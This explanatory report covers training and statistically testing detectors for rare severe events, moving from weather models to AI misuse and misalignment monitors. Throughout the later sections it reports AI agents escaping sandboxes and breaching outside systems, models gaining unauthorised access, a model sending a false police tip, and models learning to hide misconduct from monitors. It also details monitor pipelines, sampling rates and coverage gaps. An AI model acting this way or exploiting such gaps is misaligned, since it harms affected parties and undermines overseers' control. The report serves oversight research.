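The severity of the storm depends on how much the researchers allow the starting weather to change. With a penalty $\alpha$ five times as large, Fiona reached only 940 hPa, and with no penalty it reached 896. The equations ensure, at least approximately, that the storm follows from its starting weather, but not that the starting weather could occur. Fiona's altered starting weather included a mass of cold air whose temperature was close to the record for the time of year.

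Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none produced anything like the altered storm. Such a storm is probably very rare, but the method does not estimate how rare, so a developer who adds altered storms to a training set won't know how many to include. If there are too many, the detector will predict disasters too often.

The coarse grid is a more serious limit because the model can't represent the core of a hurricane. In the forecast from the real weather, it put Fiona's pressure at 976 to 990 hPa, when the true figure was around 930 to 935. Most of the strengthening came from changes outside the hurricane, which made it merge with a trough in the jet stream. When the researchers altered only the hurricane, the result was much like the ordinary forecast. FourCastNet learned nothing useful about tropical cyclones from deep winter storms, so a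 detector trained on these hybrid storms might learn little about a Category 5 hurricane in the tropics. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using their storms as training data but have not tried it. *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) does train on simulated weather, but its examples come from physics-based models with much finer detail.

### Spending simulation time on promising runs

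Running a simulator for long enough will eventually produce extreme events at the right frequency, but most of the computing goes to simulating ordinary weather. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this computing. They wanted to estimate how often a simplified climate model called PlaSim would produce a very hot week in France or the American Midwest.

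The researchers started 400 simulations on 2 July and aimed for a heat wave beginning on 1 August. At set times, a fast AI model forecast how each simulation would turn out. The algorithm copied the simulations that were heading for extreme heat and ended the less promising ones. The copies then diverged, and the algorithm repeated the selection.

Copying makes heat waves look too common, so each copy has to count for less. If one simulation becomes four, each counts for about a quarter. Suppose that 40 of the 400 simulations end in an extreme heat wave and that, after several rounds of copying, each counts for a thousandth of an ordinary one. The probability of such a heat wave in a given summer is then

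$$\frac{40 \times 0.001}{400} = 0.0001,$$

or once in 10,000 years.

Lancelin and colleagues compared their results with 50,000 ordinary simulations. Their 400 selected simulations gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary ones were accurate only for heat waves as rare as about once in 50 years. For a heat wave expected once in 10,000 years, the method needed less than a hundredth of the usual computation to produce examples. The reduction was smaller when the researchers measured it by the precision of the estimated probability, and for the rarest French heat waves it fell to a factor of ten.

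The AI model could rank the simulations by how promising they were, which was all the algorithm needed. It could not replace the simulator, because on its own it gave wrong frequencies even for heat waves that occur every decade or so. An older version of the method ranked the simulations by their current temperature, which is a poor guide to the temperature weeks later. That version found almost no events rarer than once in 100 years and wrongly suggested that heat waves could get no worse.

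This method supplies both examples and probabilities, so a developer can train on the examples in realistic proportions. But the probabilities are for heat waves in PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether the simulator's rare heat waves match real ones. If PlaSim dries out soil too slowly, for example, every heat wave it supplies will have the same fault.

A generator trained on past records takes less computing power to run but has no equations to constrain it. StormGen is one example. An earlier one, *ExGAN* (Bhatia, Jain and Hooi, 2021), moves towards extreme rainfall in stages. It learns to imitate rainfall maps, discards the least extreme ones, refills the dataset with the most extreme maps it has generated, and trains again. If it keeps the most extreme 75% each time, then after ten rounds an event that appeared in one map in 1,000 appears in about one in 56, which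 is common enough to learn from. The method needs some real extremes to start from, and any error in the generated maps can carry over into the next round.

### Why invented misuse is harder to check

A meteorologist can check an invented storm by running it on a finer grid, as Hakim and Agrawal did with Fiona. On the finest grid, the storm was slightly weaker, with a pressure of 929 hPa instead of 919, but still stronger than Sandy. Invented requests can't be checked this way, because no equation determines what a person planning an attack would type. An expert can judge whether an invented request is dangerous, but not how likely anybody is to send it or which dangerous requests are missing from the collection.

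Checking the answers is hardly easier. Somebody would have to check whether invented instructions for a weapon would work, and the most reliable test would be to follow them. Developers can use a panel of experts or another language model to reject obvious nonsense, but both will probably find it easier to recognise a bad example than to notice that a whole type of example is missing.

### Knowing how often without knowing which

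Extreme Event Aware Learning, the method by Chang and Sapsis that uses known statistics of extremes in place of examples, trains a model to make the following quantity small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(\text{prediction}_i,\ \text{truth}_i) \;+\; \lambda\, W_1(\text{predicted severities},\ \text{known severities}).$$

The first part is the ordinary training error on the $n$ examples. The second part compares the whole range of severities that the model predicts with the range that the developers believe to be right, and $\lambda$ controls how much this comparison counts. $W_1$, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far one set of values has to move to match the other. Suppose that a model predicts peak rainfall of 20, 30, 40 and 50 millimetres on four days, while the known statistics imply 20, 30, 40 and 110. The distance is

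$$\frac{0+0+0+60}{4} = 15.$$

The model can reduce it by predicting far more rain on one of the days, even if no training example ever had 110 millimetres.

Chang and Sapsis tested this on United States rainfall, using a model to turn coarse maps into detailed ones. They had coarse maps for 25 years but matching detailed maps for only half a year, which included none of the extremes of interest. A conventionally trained model missed the extreme rainfall entirely. The new model closely matched the frequency of extreme daily peaks over the full 25 years, though its typical error at individual points was 8% higher.

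The known statistics in this test came from the 25 years of detailed maps excluded from the model's training data. A developer without those maps would have to get the statistics from theory or other records, and could be wrong. When Chang and Sapsis varied the assumed frequency of extremes from too low to much too high, the error at individual points rose by 21%.

The larger problem for a detector is that knowing how often severe cases occur does not show which cases are severe. On one of the days that Chang and Sapsis illustrate, the model produced extreme rain where there was none. In a simpler test, they trained the model 20 times from different starting points, and the missing peak appeared in widely different places. If the company knew from other firms that one request in 20,000 is severe, it could train its detector to give very high scores to 20 of its 400,000 requests. The detector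 might well give those scores to the 20 crudest requests, which would match the known frequency exactly but leave the careful requests with the lowest scores.

The method therefore suits flood planning better than deciding which requests to block. It may still help with warnings if the input strongly indicates severity, such as a coarse map that already shows heavy rain.

### Giving a language model the policy

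A company can also skip the examples and put its rules in a prompt for a capable language model. This works well for blatant requests, as the tests by Mariaccia and colleagues showed, but disguised ones are harder to detect.

Sharma and colleagues compared this approach with their trained classifiers on requests that people had disguised. They prompted a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in three ways: with instructions alone, with an invitation to reason first, and with 32 labelled examples. The trained classifiers, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, did better than all three, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less to run. Adding examples to the prompt generally improved the larger model's results, but it also makes each request more expensive because the model has to process the whole prompt every time.

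Safety training may also affect what a language model classifies as harmful. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked best when they started from a model without any safety training. They suspect that a safety-trained model may classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, even though the rules forbid only some of them. A model that is only prompted has the same tendency and gets no further training to correct it.

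The main advantage of a policy is speed. A company that learns of a new danger in the morning can add a sentence about it to the prompt and have a working detector by the afternoon. It can then use the same sentence to generate training examples for a better detector, though both detectors will miss any danger that nobody has thought to describe.

### Flagging whatever is unusual

An anomaly detector learns what ordinary cases look like and flags any case that differs too much from them, so it needs no description of the danger. This seems to suit severe events, which are rare almost by definition. It also avoids the low scores that unfamiliar requests would probably get, based on Kang and colleagues' results.

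But unusual and harmful are different properties. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a request with features $x$ is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})\;P(\text{harmful})}{P(x)}.$$

An anomaly detector estimates only $P(x)$, the probability of seeing request $x$, and raises an alarm when it is low. This correctly ranks requests by how likely they are to be harmful if $P(x\mid\text{harmful})$ is about the same for every request, meaning that people with harmful aims are about equally likely to send any of them. That is rarely true. A question in Icelandic about knitting patterns is very unusual on most services, but it is at least as unusual among harmful requests, so its rarity is not evidence of harm.

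The opposite error, passing a dangerous request, is worse. A polite, technical request from someone planning an attack may look like thousands of others from professional chemists. Its $P(x)$ would then be high, and the anomaly detector would pass it regardless of how many people the attack could kill.

Even when severe requests tend to be unusual, unusual but harmless requests will outnumber them. Suppose the company flags the most unusual 1% of its archive, which is 4,000 requests, and these include ten of its twenty severe requests. Only one flagged request in 400 is then severe, and the detector misses the other ten. Anomaly detection works better where ordinary cases are all alike, as with a machine that repeats the same movement all day. For a general-purpose assistant, it may be more useful for choosing requests for people to read, since a reviewer who finds a new kind of danger can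 add it to the policy.

### How much do a few real cases add?

A few labelled cases can make up for much of what anomaly detection lacks, because a detector can learn from them which kinds of unusual cases matter. *ADBench* (2022) compared methods on 57 datasets. Most semi-supervised methods, which learn from a few labelled anomalies and a large amount of unlabelled data, beat the best method that uses no labels once 1% of the anomalies were labelled. Most methods that learn only from labelled data needed 10% to do so.

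The number of severe examples probably matters more than their share of the training data. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), methods that don't use labels worked best until the training data contained 20 to 50 examples of faults. Beyond that, methods that use labels improved quickly with more examples, while those that don't hardly improved. The company's twenty severe requests would be at the bottom of that range.

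*Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found a lower requirement on two sets of industrial measurements, where detectors trained on labels beat those trained without them when given five to seven recorded failures, but not when given three or fewer. So few may have been enough because each failure lasted for some time and contributed many measurements. Counting separate events rather than individual examples is a sensible precaution for requests too. If one user sent fifteen of the company's twenty severe requests and five others sent one each, the company has seen how only six people word such requests.

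More examples don't always help. *SERAG* (2026) describes a detector that finds false or abnormal entries in databases of linked facts. Its average precision across thresholds rose from 0.231 to 0.382 as labelled anomalies rose from 1% to 20% of its training data, but a rival detector did best with 2.5% in one version of the test and with 1% in another. The LSTM for Swiss rivers also gained little from the large floods in its training data.

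During training, developers can repeat the rare cases they have. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a model that adds fine detail to coarse weather maps. Its developers sampled the tropics eight times as often as the rest of the world during training, because tropical cyclones are rare. Predictions of extreme rain and wind in cyclones improved, with no significant loss elsewhere. But repetition doesn't add variety, and a model that sees the same twenty requests hundreds of times may just memorise them.

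A few severe cases can also help researchers find more. *AnomalyMatch* (2025) started with ten labelled images of one type of galaxy. The model ranked the unlabelled images, then the researchers added ten more labelled examples and retrained it. After three rounds, the top 1% of its ranking contained only that type. The task was much easier than finding severe requests, because that type made up a quarter of the collection. If only one request in 20,000 is severe, reviewers may read thousands of highly ranked requests before they find another.

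In nearly all of these experiments, the test anomalies were of the same kinds as the labelled ones. The results suggest that a few dozen real cases are valuable if future severe cases resemble them, but are much weaker evidence that twenty past requests will prepare a detector for a new kind of attack. The company could combine its sources, for instance by using a generator to write variations on the twenty requests and drawing on the written rules for dangers that none of those requests involved.

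| Substitute | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Related harms or proxy tasks | Severe cases share the signs of harm found in the available data | Severe cases that are harmful for a different reason |
| Generated requests | The rules cover the danger, and the generator can write realistic examples | Dangers missing from the rules, and styles the generator never uses |
| Storms altered by gradient descent | The simulator is realistic, and the altered starting weather could occur | Details too fine for the simulator, and any use that needs probabilities |
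| Rare-event sampling | The simulator produces extremes with the right frequency | Extremes that the simulator gets wrong |
| Known statistics of extremes | The statistics are right, and the inputs contain clues to severity | Deciding which individual case is severe |
| A written policy | The language model understands the rules and can apply them | Disguised requests, and dangers that nobody has described |
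| Anomaly detection | Harmful cases look unusual, and few harmless ones do | Severe cases that look ordinary, and services with varied users |
| A few real cases | Future severe cases resemble past ones | New kinds of severe case, and examples that all come from one source |

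## How can a detector be tested on events that have hardly ever happened?

Suppose the company trains its detector only on mild requests, and the detector then flags all twenty severe ones. Its measured recall is 100%, but twenty cases are too few to show that it will rarely miss a severe request in future.

### What twenty out of twenty shows

Let $m$ be the true miss rate, the share of severe requests that the detector would miss if the company had an endless supply to test it on. If the twenty requests are independent draws from that supply, the detector catches all of them with probability $(1-m)^{20}$. A detector that misses 5% of severe requests would catch all twenty 36% of the time, and one that misses 10% would do so 12% of the time.

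By convention, statisticians rule out a miss rate if it would produce a result this good less than 5% of the time. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of

$$(1-m)^{20} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139.$$

At 95% confidence, the miss rate could be as high as 13.9%, or about one severe request in seven. The 95% means that a company that always calculates this upper limit the same way will set it too low at most 5% of the time.

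The same reasoning gives the number of cases needed to support a stronger claim. To show that recall is at least 99%, the company needs enough cases that a detector with a recall of exactly 99% would rarely catch them all:

$$0.99^{n} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} = 298.1.$$

That means 299 severe cases without a miss. Because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3, a handy approximation is that $n$ cases without a miss limit the miss rate to about $3/n$. A single miss makes the requirement much stricter:

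| Recall to show at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The company has to choose the number of cases before the test. If it plans on 299, sees one miss and extends the test to 473, it gets two chances to pass, so its confidence is below 95%. If the detector missed two of the twenty requests the company has, the true miss rate could be as high as 28%.

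Few fields have 299 severe cases. Between July and October 2026, four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluations, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company. Even if every incident were severe and unrelated to the others, a detector that caught all 30 could still have a miss rate of 9.5%.

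All these limits also assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones. If a new kind of attack appears, the limits don't apply to it, however many old cases the detector caught.

### Why most alarms are false

The detector also has to pick severe cases out of a huge number of harmless ones. Suppose that one session in 100,000 is harmful, where a session is one continuous piece of work with an AI system, and that the detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. This is what happens in ten million sessions:

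| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 10,000 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,989,900 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alarms are real, which is 0.9%. In general, with recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about $r\,b$, or nine false alarms per million harmless sessions. The company can at least test this, because harmless sessions are plentiful. By the $3/n$ rule, the test would require about 333,000 harmless sessions with no alarms.

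Developers can easily overlook the problem if they test on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions, because the same detector would have a precision of 99.9% on such a test.

Snowflake, a company that sells data software, has a detector that reads records of what AI agents did and looks for users directing them towards cyber misuse. Reviewers checked 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged. They confirmed 21 detections, marked 2 as candidates, left 26 undecided for lack of context and found that the other 561 were authorised engineering and security work. That is a precision of 3.4%, or 8.0% if all 28 open cases are real. If each review took 20 minutes, the reviewers spent almost ten hours per confirmed detection.

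These are Snowflake's own figures, and the company warns against reading them as accuracy in production, partly because the detector itself selected the sessions. For the same reason, the figures don't measure recall, so the number of harmful sessions the detector missed is unknown.

The usual remedy is to run a second, more resource-intensive check on whatever the first one flags. If a second model keeps 90% of the real alarms above and 1% of the false ones, 81 real and 100 false alarms remain. Precision rises to 45%, while overall recall falls to 81%. This calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent, which is optimistic because both probably tend to misclassify the same sessions.

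OpenAI's system for watching its own AI agents has several such stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) lists probes on the agent's activations, a model that reviews what the probes flag, an agent that investigates further, and a final automated investigation before people respond. False alarms still limit the system's use. According to the Spanish-language report Diario TI's *OpenAI*, only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from other work reach people in office hours, and OpenAI has switched off staff alerts about internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A detector can therefore flag a severe case correctly without anyone acting on it in time.

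### Dividing a handful of cases

Once the company has used a severe case to train the detector, set its threshold, reword a prompt or choose between versions, that case can no longer serve as an independent test. Suppose the company builds ten versions, each with a true recall of 80%, and tests them on the same ten severe requests. If their errors are unrelated, there is a 68% chance that at least one version will catch all ten. The company would probably choose that version and report a recall of 100%.

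There are four common ways to divide the cases, and they answer different questions:

| Division | Severe cases in training | What the test measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed holdout | A random share | Recall on cases like those in training | Few cases on either side |
| Severity holdout | None | Whether mild cases are enough | Nothing about the value of severe examples |
| One incident out at a time | All but one incident in each round | Recall on a new incident | Tests several detectors, none of them the final one |
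| Split by date | Those before a chosen date | Recall on later events | Often very few recent cases |

A fixed holdout is the simplest test. If the company trains on ten severe requests and tests on the other ten, a perfect score only puts an upper limit of 25.9% on the miss rate. The severity holdout tests on all twenty, which lowers that limit to 13.9%. This method suits a company that intends to leave severe cases out of its finished detector anyway.

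To find out how much severe examples would help, the company could train a second detector on ten of them and compare it with the first on the other ten. Comparing detectors takes fewer cases than proving high recall, because only the requests on which they disagree matter. If the second detector catches six requests that the first misses, and misses none that the first catches, the result is unlikely to be luck. If the detectors were equally good, six disagreements would all favour the same one only about 3% of the time.

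Leaving out one incident at a time makes better use of the data. Suppose, as before, that one user sent fifteen of the twenty requests and five others sent one each. The company trains six detectors, leaving a different person's requests out of each one's training data, and tests each detector on the requests left out. Every request is used once for testing and five times for training.

If the six detectors catch all twenty requests, the company has succeeded on six incidents, not twenty, so the limit on the miss rate is $1-0.05^{1/6}$, or 39.3%. If the only failure is on the user with fifteen requests, recall is 25% counted by request but 83% counted by person, so the company should report both figures.

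### Keeping copies together

Random splits are unreliable when one incident supplies many of the cases. If the company picks five of its twenty requests at random for testing, 15,503 of the 15,504 possible test sets will include at least one request from the user who sent fifteen. At least ten of that user's other requests will be in the training data. The detector can then pass the test by recognising that person's turns of phrase, which won't help it detect requests from anyone else.

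For this reason, all versions of an incident have to stay on the same side of the split, including repeated attempts, translations, rephrased copies, separate sessions from one attack, and reruns. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes restarting recorded tasks from the same point so that a model can continue them afresh. A developer could produce a thousand variations this way, but they would all still be versions of one incident. Pereira and colleagues followed the same principle when they kept all the file paths from a storage system together.

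How broad the groups should be depends on what the company wants to know. Grouping requests by sender tests how well the detector works on requests from a new person. To test it on a new kind of danger, the company has to leave every request about one kind of danger out of training, whoever sent it.

Events that look separate can also have a common cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and in each case a misconfiguration had connected the model to the internet while its instructions said it was in a simulation. A detector trained on three of them would easily recognise the fourth. It would be safer to count the four as one group when estimating how well a detector will recognise an agent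 that misbehaves in a different setting.

### Testing on the future

A split by date comes closest to how the company will use the detector. The detector trains on everything before, say, 1 July and is tested on everything after. New slang, new products and new kinds of attack appear only in the test, as they would in real use, whereas a random split lets the detector train on later attacks before being tested on earlier ones. An attack that began in June and ended in August should go entirely on one side of the split.

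The main problem is that severe cases don't arrive evenly over time. If 18 of the 20 requests came before July, a perfect score on the remaining two would be compatible with a miss rate of 78%. The company can repeat the test with several cutoff dates, always training on earlier data and testing on later data. With so few cases, a split by date is more useful for revealing failures than for proving high recall.

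### When to train on everything

Once testing is over, the company can train a final detector on all its severe cases, if the law and its own safety rules allow it. The final detector will probably be at least as good as the tested ones, because it has more examples. Nobody can use those cases to measure its recall, though, because it was trained on all of them. The company can report only how well detectors built by the same method did on severe cases left out of their training.

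That figure is a fair guide if the method stays the same. The company should settle on the model, the settings and the rule for choosing the threshold before the last round of tests, and change only the training data afterwards. Retraining shifts the scores, so the company should use the same rule to set a new threshold. A rule such as "flag 0.1% of harmless sessions" still works after retraining and needs no severe cases.

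Training on every severe case makes sense when new ones arrive regularly, since the company can test the current detector on each new case before adding it to the training data. If the next one may be years away, the company might prefer to keep some cases out of training. Otherwise it would have no independent way to compare next year's detector with this year's.

Alarms can lose their value as evidence in a related way. If developers reward an AI model less whenever a monitor (a detector that watches the model's behaviour) flags its reasoning, the model may learn to hide misconduct instead of avoiding it, and alarms would become rarer without the behaviour improving. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI has seen agents do this. The company therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a training example, and keeps the example in training.

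### Looking where there was no alarm

The cases a detector misses are in the traffic it didn't flag, so a developer has to look there to find them. Reading all of that traffic would defeat the purpose of having a detector, but the developer can read a random sample.

In OpenAI's system, the first-stage probes send a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next stage for review. Diario TI reports that the company is still assessing whether its probes can detect unknown forms of misbehaviour. According to NDTV Profit, training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, so no sample is needed there.

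If the probes miss $k$ incidents, each in a single session, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^{k}.$$

The audit has a 5% chance of catching a single missed incident, and about a 90% chance of catching at least one if there are 45. It is therefore likely to reveal that the probes regularly miss something, but unlikely to catch a particular disaster.

An audit can find no missed incidents even when the detector has missed many. If it had missed 58, a 5% sample would include none of them slightly more than 5% of the time, so the company couldn't rule that number out. If the detector had caught 90 incidents in the same period, its recall could be as low as 90 out of 148, or 61%.

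The reviewer also has to recognise the missed incidents in the sample. If it recognises 70% of them, each missed incident has a 3.5% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one of 45 falls from 90% to 80%. If the second model has the same blind spot as the first, the chance is close to zero however large the sample is. Sending a small part of the sample to a human expert would be sensible.

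Attacks that spread over many sessions are easier to sample but harder to recognise. A 5% sample of sessions has a 64% chance of including at least one from an attack that spans twenty. That session may look harmless on its own, so a reviewer needs to be able to look up the attack's other sessions.

### Spending the audit more carefully

Reviewing a uniform sample wastes most of the effort. In the earlier example, the detector missed ten harmful sessions among ten million. A 5% audit would mean reviewing about half a million sessions for a 40% chance of including at least one of those ten.

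The company could sample some sessions more heavily than others. Suppose it reviews half of the top-scoring 1% of unflagged sessions and 4.5% of the rest, which is still about 5% in total. If six of the ten missed sessions are in the top-scoring group, the chance of reviewing at least one missed session rises from 40% to 98.7%. If all ten have low scores, like the careful request in the earlier example, the chance falls slightly, to 37%.

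To estimate the total number of misses, the company has to weight each miss it finds by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. A miss from the half-sampled group counts as two, and a miss from the rest counts as about 22. The company could also sample more heavily where an AI agent has powerful permissions, since a miss there may do more damage.

Monitoring that reviews only a small sample of traffic is likely to miss rare incidents. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and the four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations fell within that traffic. If each incident occupied one transcript, the chance that the sample would include any of them was about 0.8%. A 95% chance would have required 1,497 incidents.

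### Traffic that nobody included

A random sample represents only the records from which the developer draws it, and a developer can easily leave some out. Anthropic, for example, first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a Claude model could have reached the internet, and identified three incidents. The search missed another set of transcripts with internet access. Staff came across these in August 2026, while gathering material for the evaluation organisation METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them.

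Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, then had a Claude model examine the remaining 9.2 million more closely. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The second scan is considerably better evidence than the first, but the only direct check on its recall is that it found four incidents Anthropic already knew about. Four out of four is compatible with a miss rate of 53%, even if the four were independent and nobody had designed the search with them in mind. The first pass was also suited to incidents involving the internet, so it would probably miss an agent that sabotaged a file on an isolated computer.

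OpenAI had a gap in coverage too. METR and the research organisation Redwood Research tested an earlier version of its monitoring in July and August 2026. Diario TI's report on OpenAI says they found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July. If a detector covers 90% of the traffic and catches 95% of the severe cases there, and severe cases are equally common in the rest, its overall recall is

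$$0.90 \times 0.95 = 85.5\%.$$

A test on recorded cases measures how often a monitor detects the cases it is shown, but not whether the monitor is running where a new case occurs. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside an AI company should check separately whether monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally and whether they would detect a rogue agent.

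### Replaying a past incident

Developers can also run a detector on the record of a real incident and see whether it raises an alarm. This takes little effort and doesn't rely on invented cases. OpenAI has published a prominent example.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated environment during cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running in those evaluations. The company later expanded its monitoring considerably and replayed the recorded behaviour through the new system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging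 Face.

The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI believes the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". The replay supports part of this claim by showing that the records contained enough evidence to justify an alarm and that the new system could find it quickly. An OpenAI technical report on the incident had already concluded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

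The replay is a much weaker measure of recall, because OpenAI strengthened the monitors after the event. Even if nobody adjusted them using the recording, the engineers knew what had gone wrong when they decided what to improve. The incident should therefore be counted among the training cases. It would be alarming if a detector missed it, but success was expected. Diario TI also reports that OpenAI carried out the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

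Even if the monitors had been finished before the incident, the replay would have been only one test. With one case instead of twenty, the formula from the start of this section gives a miss rate of up to 95%.

A replay of the incident alone also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that flagged every session would have caught the escape even sooner. OpenAI's monitors are clearly more selective, but the company published no detection rates. Replaying the incident among ordinary sessions from the same week would be more informative, because it would show how many other alerts the team would have received before the real one.

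Staff might not have acted in time, even with a lead of 30 hours. The incident took place in evaluations, and Diario TI's account implies that evaluation alerts reach people only in office hours. Thirty hours is enough to cover a night but not a weekend, which lasts 63 hours from six o'clock on Friday evening to nine o'clock on Monday morning. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. It would then matter much less when an alert came.

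### Making replays more informative

The result of a replay can depend heavily on what the detector sees. METR examined an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. According to Diario TI's comparison of the three companies, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Replays should therefore use the same inputs, threshold and prompt as the detector in daily use, and should be repeated several times if its answers vary.

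An old incident is a better test of a detector that has not been changed in response to it. A company can save a copy of its detector every month and, when an incident comes to light, replay it on the last copy saved before it happened. This is a split by date with one test case. Companies could also exchange incident records. OpenAI's engineers did not design their monitors around the incidents at Anthropic, so replaying those would be closer to an independent test, though not fully independent, because engineers at both companies read the same news. Twelve such replays without a miss would limit the miss rate to 22%, if the incidents had different causes.

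The opinion piece in TechRadar recommends replays for another purpose, advising companies that use AI agents to replay an incident through their own detectors before switching the agent back on. This is a sound minimum requirement, because a detector that still misses a known attack isn't ready. But passing the replay doesn't show that the detector would catch a different attack, just as passing a test for every bug already fixed doesn't show that a program has no other bugs.

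In September 2026, after the July incident, a model in a live OpenAI training run found a way onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than the replay in one respect, because the alarm and the human response both happened under real conditions. But the case is on record at least partly because the monitors caught it, and an escape they missed might not be. The case therefore shows that the system can work, but adds little to an estimate of how often it does.

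Tests should also measure how long detection takes. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, and that the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. A recall figure could still count that incident as detected. For most severe events, developers should instead report the share caught before the harm occurred, which requires recording the times of both the alarm and the harm.

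### When the record is clean

A long period without a severe alarm could mean that no severe event occurred or that the detector missed one. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that by March 2026 an OpenAI system had examined tens of millions of records of the company's coding agents at work over five months. About 1,000 conversations led to alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none led to an alert of the highest severity.

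Take ten million sessions as a round number. By the $3/n$ rule, zero alarms mean that the rate of top-level alarms is probably below 3 in 10 million. But that rate is the base rate multiplied by the recall:

$$b \times r \le \frac{3}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

If the system catches 90% of severe incidents, ten million sessions without an alarm mean there is at most about one incident in every three million sessions. If it catches 1%, there could be one in every 33,000, or 300 in the ten million. We therefore can't tell from the number of alarms alone whether the model is safe or the detector is poor. The Hugging Face incident came four months later, in evaluations where no such monitors were running.

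METR drew a similar distinction in October 2026, when it assessed Anthropic's account of the risk that its models would cause serious harm through misaligned behaviour (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). According to Diario TI's summary, METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. It pointed to areas with reduced monitoring and to human reviews that came days late.

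Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they did not test the monitors. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it made no redactions. Their conclusion still matters for anyone relying on a clean record, because if past models caused little harm only because their capabilities were limited, that record is weak evidence of how the same monitors would perform with a more capable model.

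Waiting for more data may not provide enough cases to test a detector. OpenAI notes in *How we measure alignment* that rare failures may take a long time to observe, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine traffic. If one session in ten million contained a severe incident, the company would need about three billion sessions to collect 299 incidents, and it would have to find them all without relying on the detector being tested. By then it would probably have replaced both the detector and the model several times. OpenAI therefore also has AI agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The resulting test cases are invented, so they have the weaknesses already described.

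## Why can scoring only the severe cases mislead?

Testing a forecast or a detector only on severe cases can mislead, even when those cases matter most, because the test cases are chosen by how they turned out. Choosing them this way can make the best possible forecast look too cautious and a useless detector look perfect. This problem was at the centre of a 2026 dispute over whether AI weather models can predict record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

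### How a perfect forecast seems to underestimate extremes

Suppose that an outcome $Y$, such as how far tomorrow's temperature will be from normal, is the sum of two independent parts:

$$Y = P + U.$$

A forecaster can work out $P$ from today's weather but cannot know $U$. Both parts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Since $U$ averages zero, forecasting $P$ gives the smallest average squared error.

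Now take only the days on which the outcome was 4. An outcome that high usually requires both parts to be high, and because they vary equally, each contributes 2 on average. In general,

$$E[P \mid Y=y] = \frac{\text{Var}(P)}{\text{Var}(P)+\text{Var}(U)}\,y = \frac{y}{2}.$$

The forecast therefore averages 2 on days when the outcome was 4, so a perfect forecaster seems to underestimate extremes by half. The average shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, from 1 for an outcome of 2 to 3 for an outcome of 6. The problem disappears if we choose days by the forecast instead, because the outcome averages 2 on days with a forecast of 2.

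A worse forecaster can exploit this by adding 2 to every forecast. On days with an outcome of 4, the exaggerated forecast averages 4. Its mean squared error on those days is 0.5, compared with 4.5 for the honest forecast. Over all days, however, its error is 5, compared with 1 for the honest forecast.
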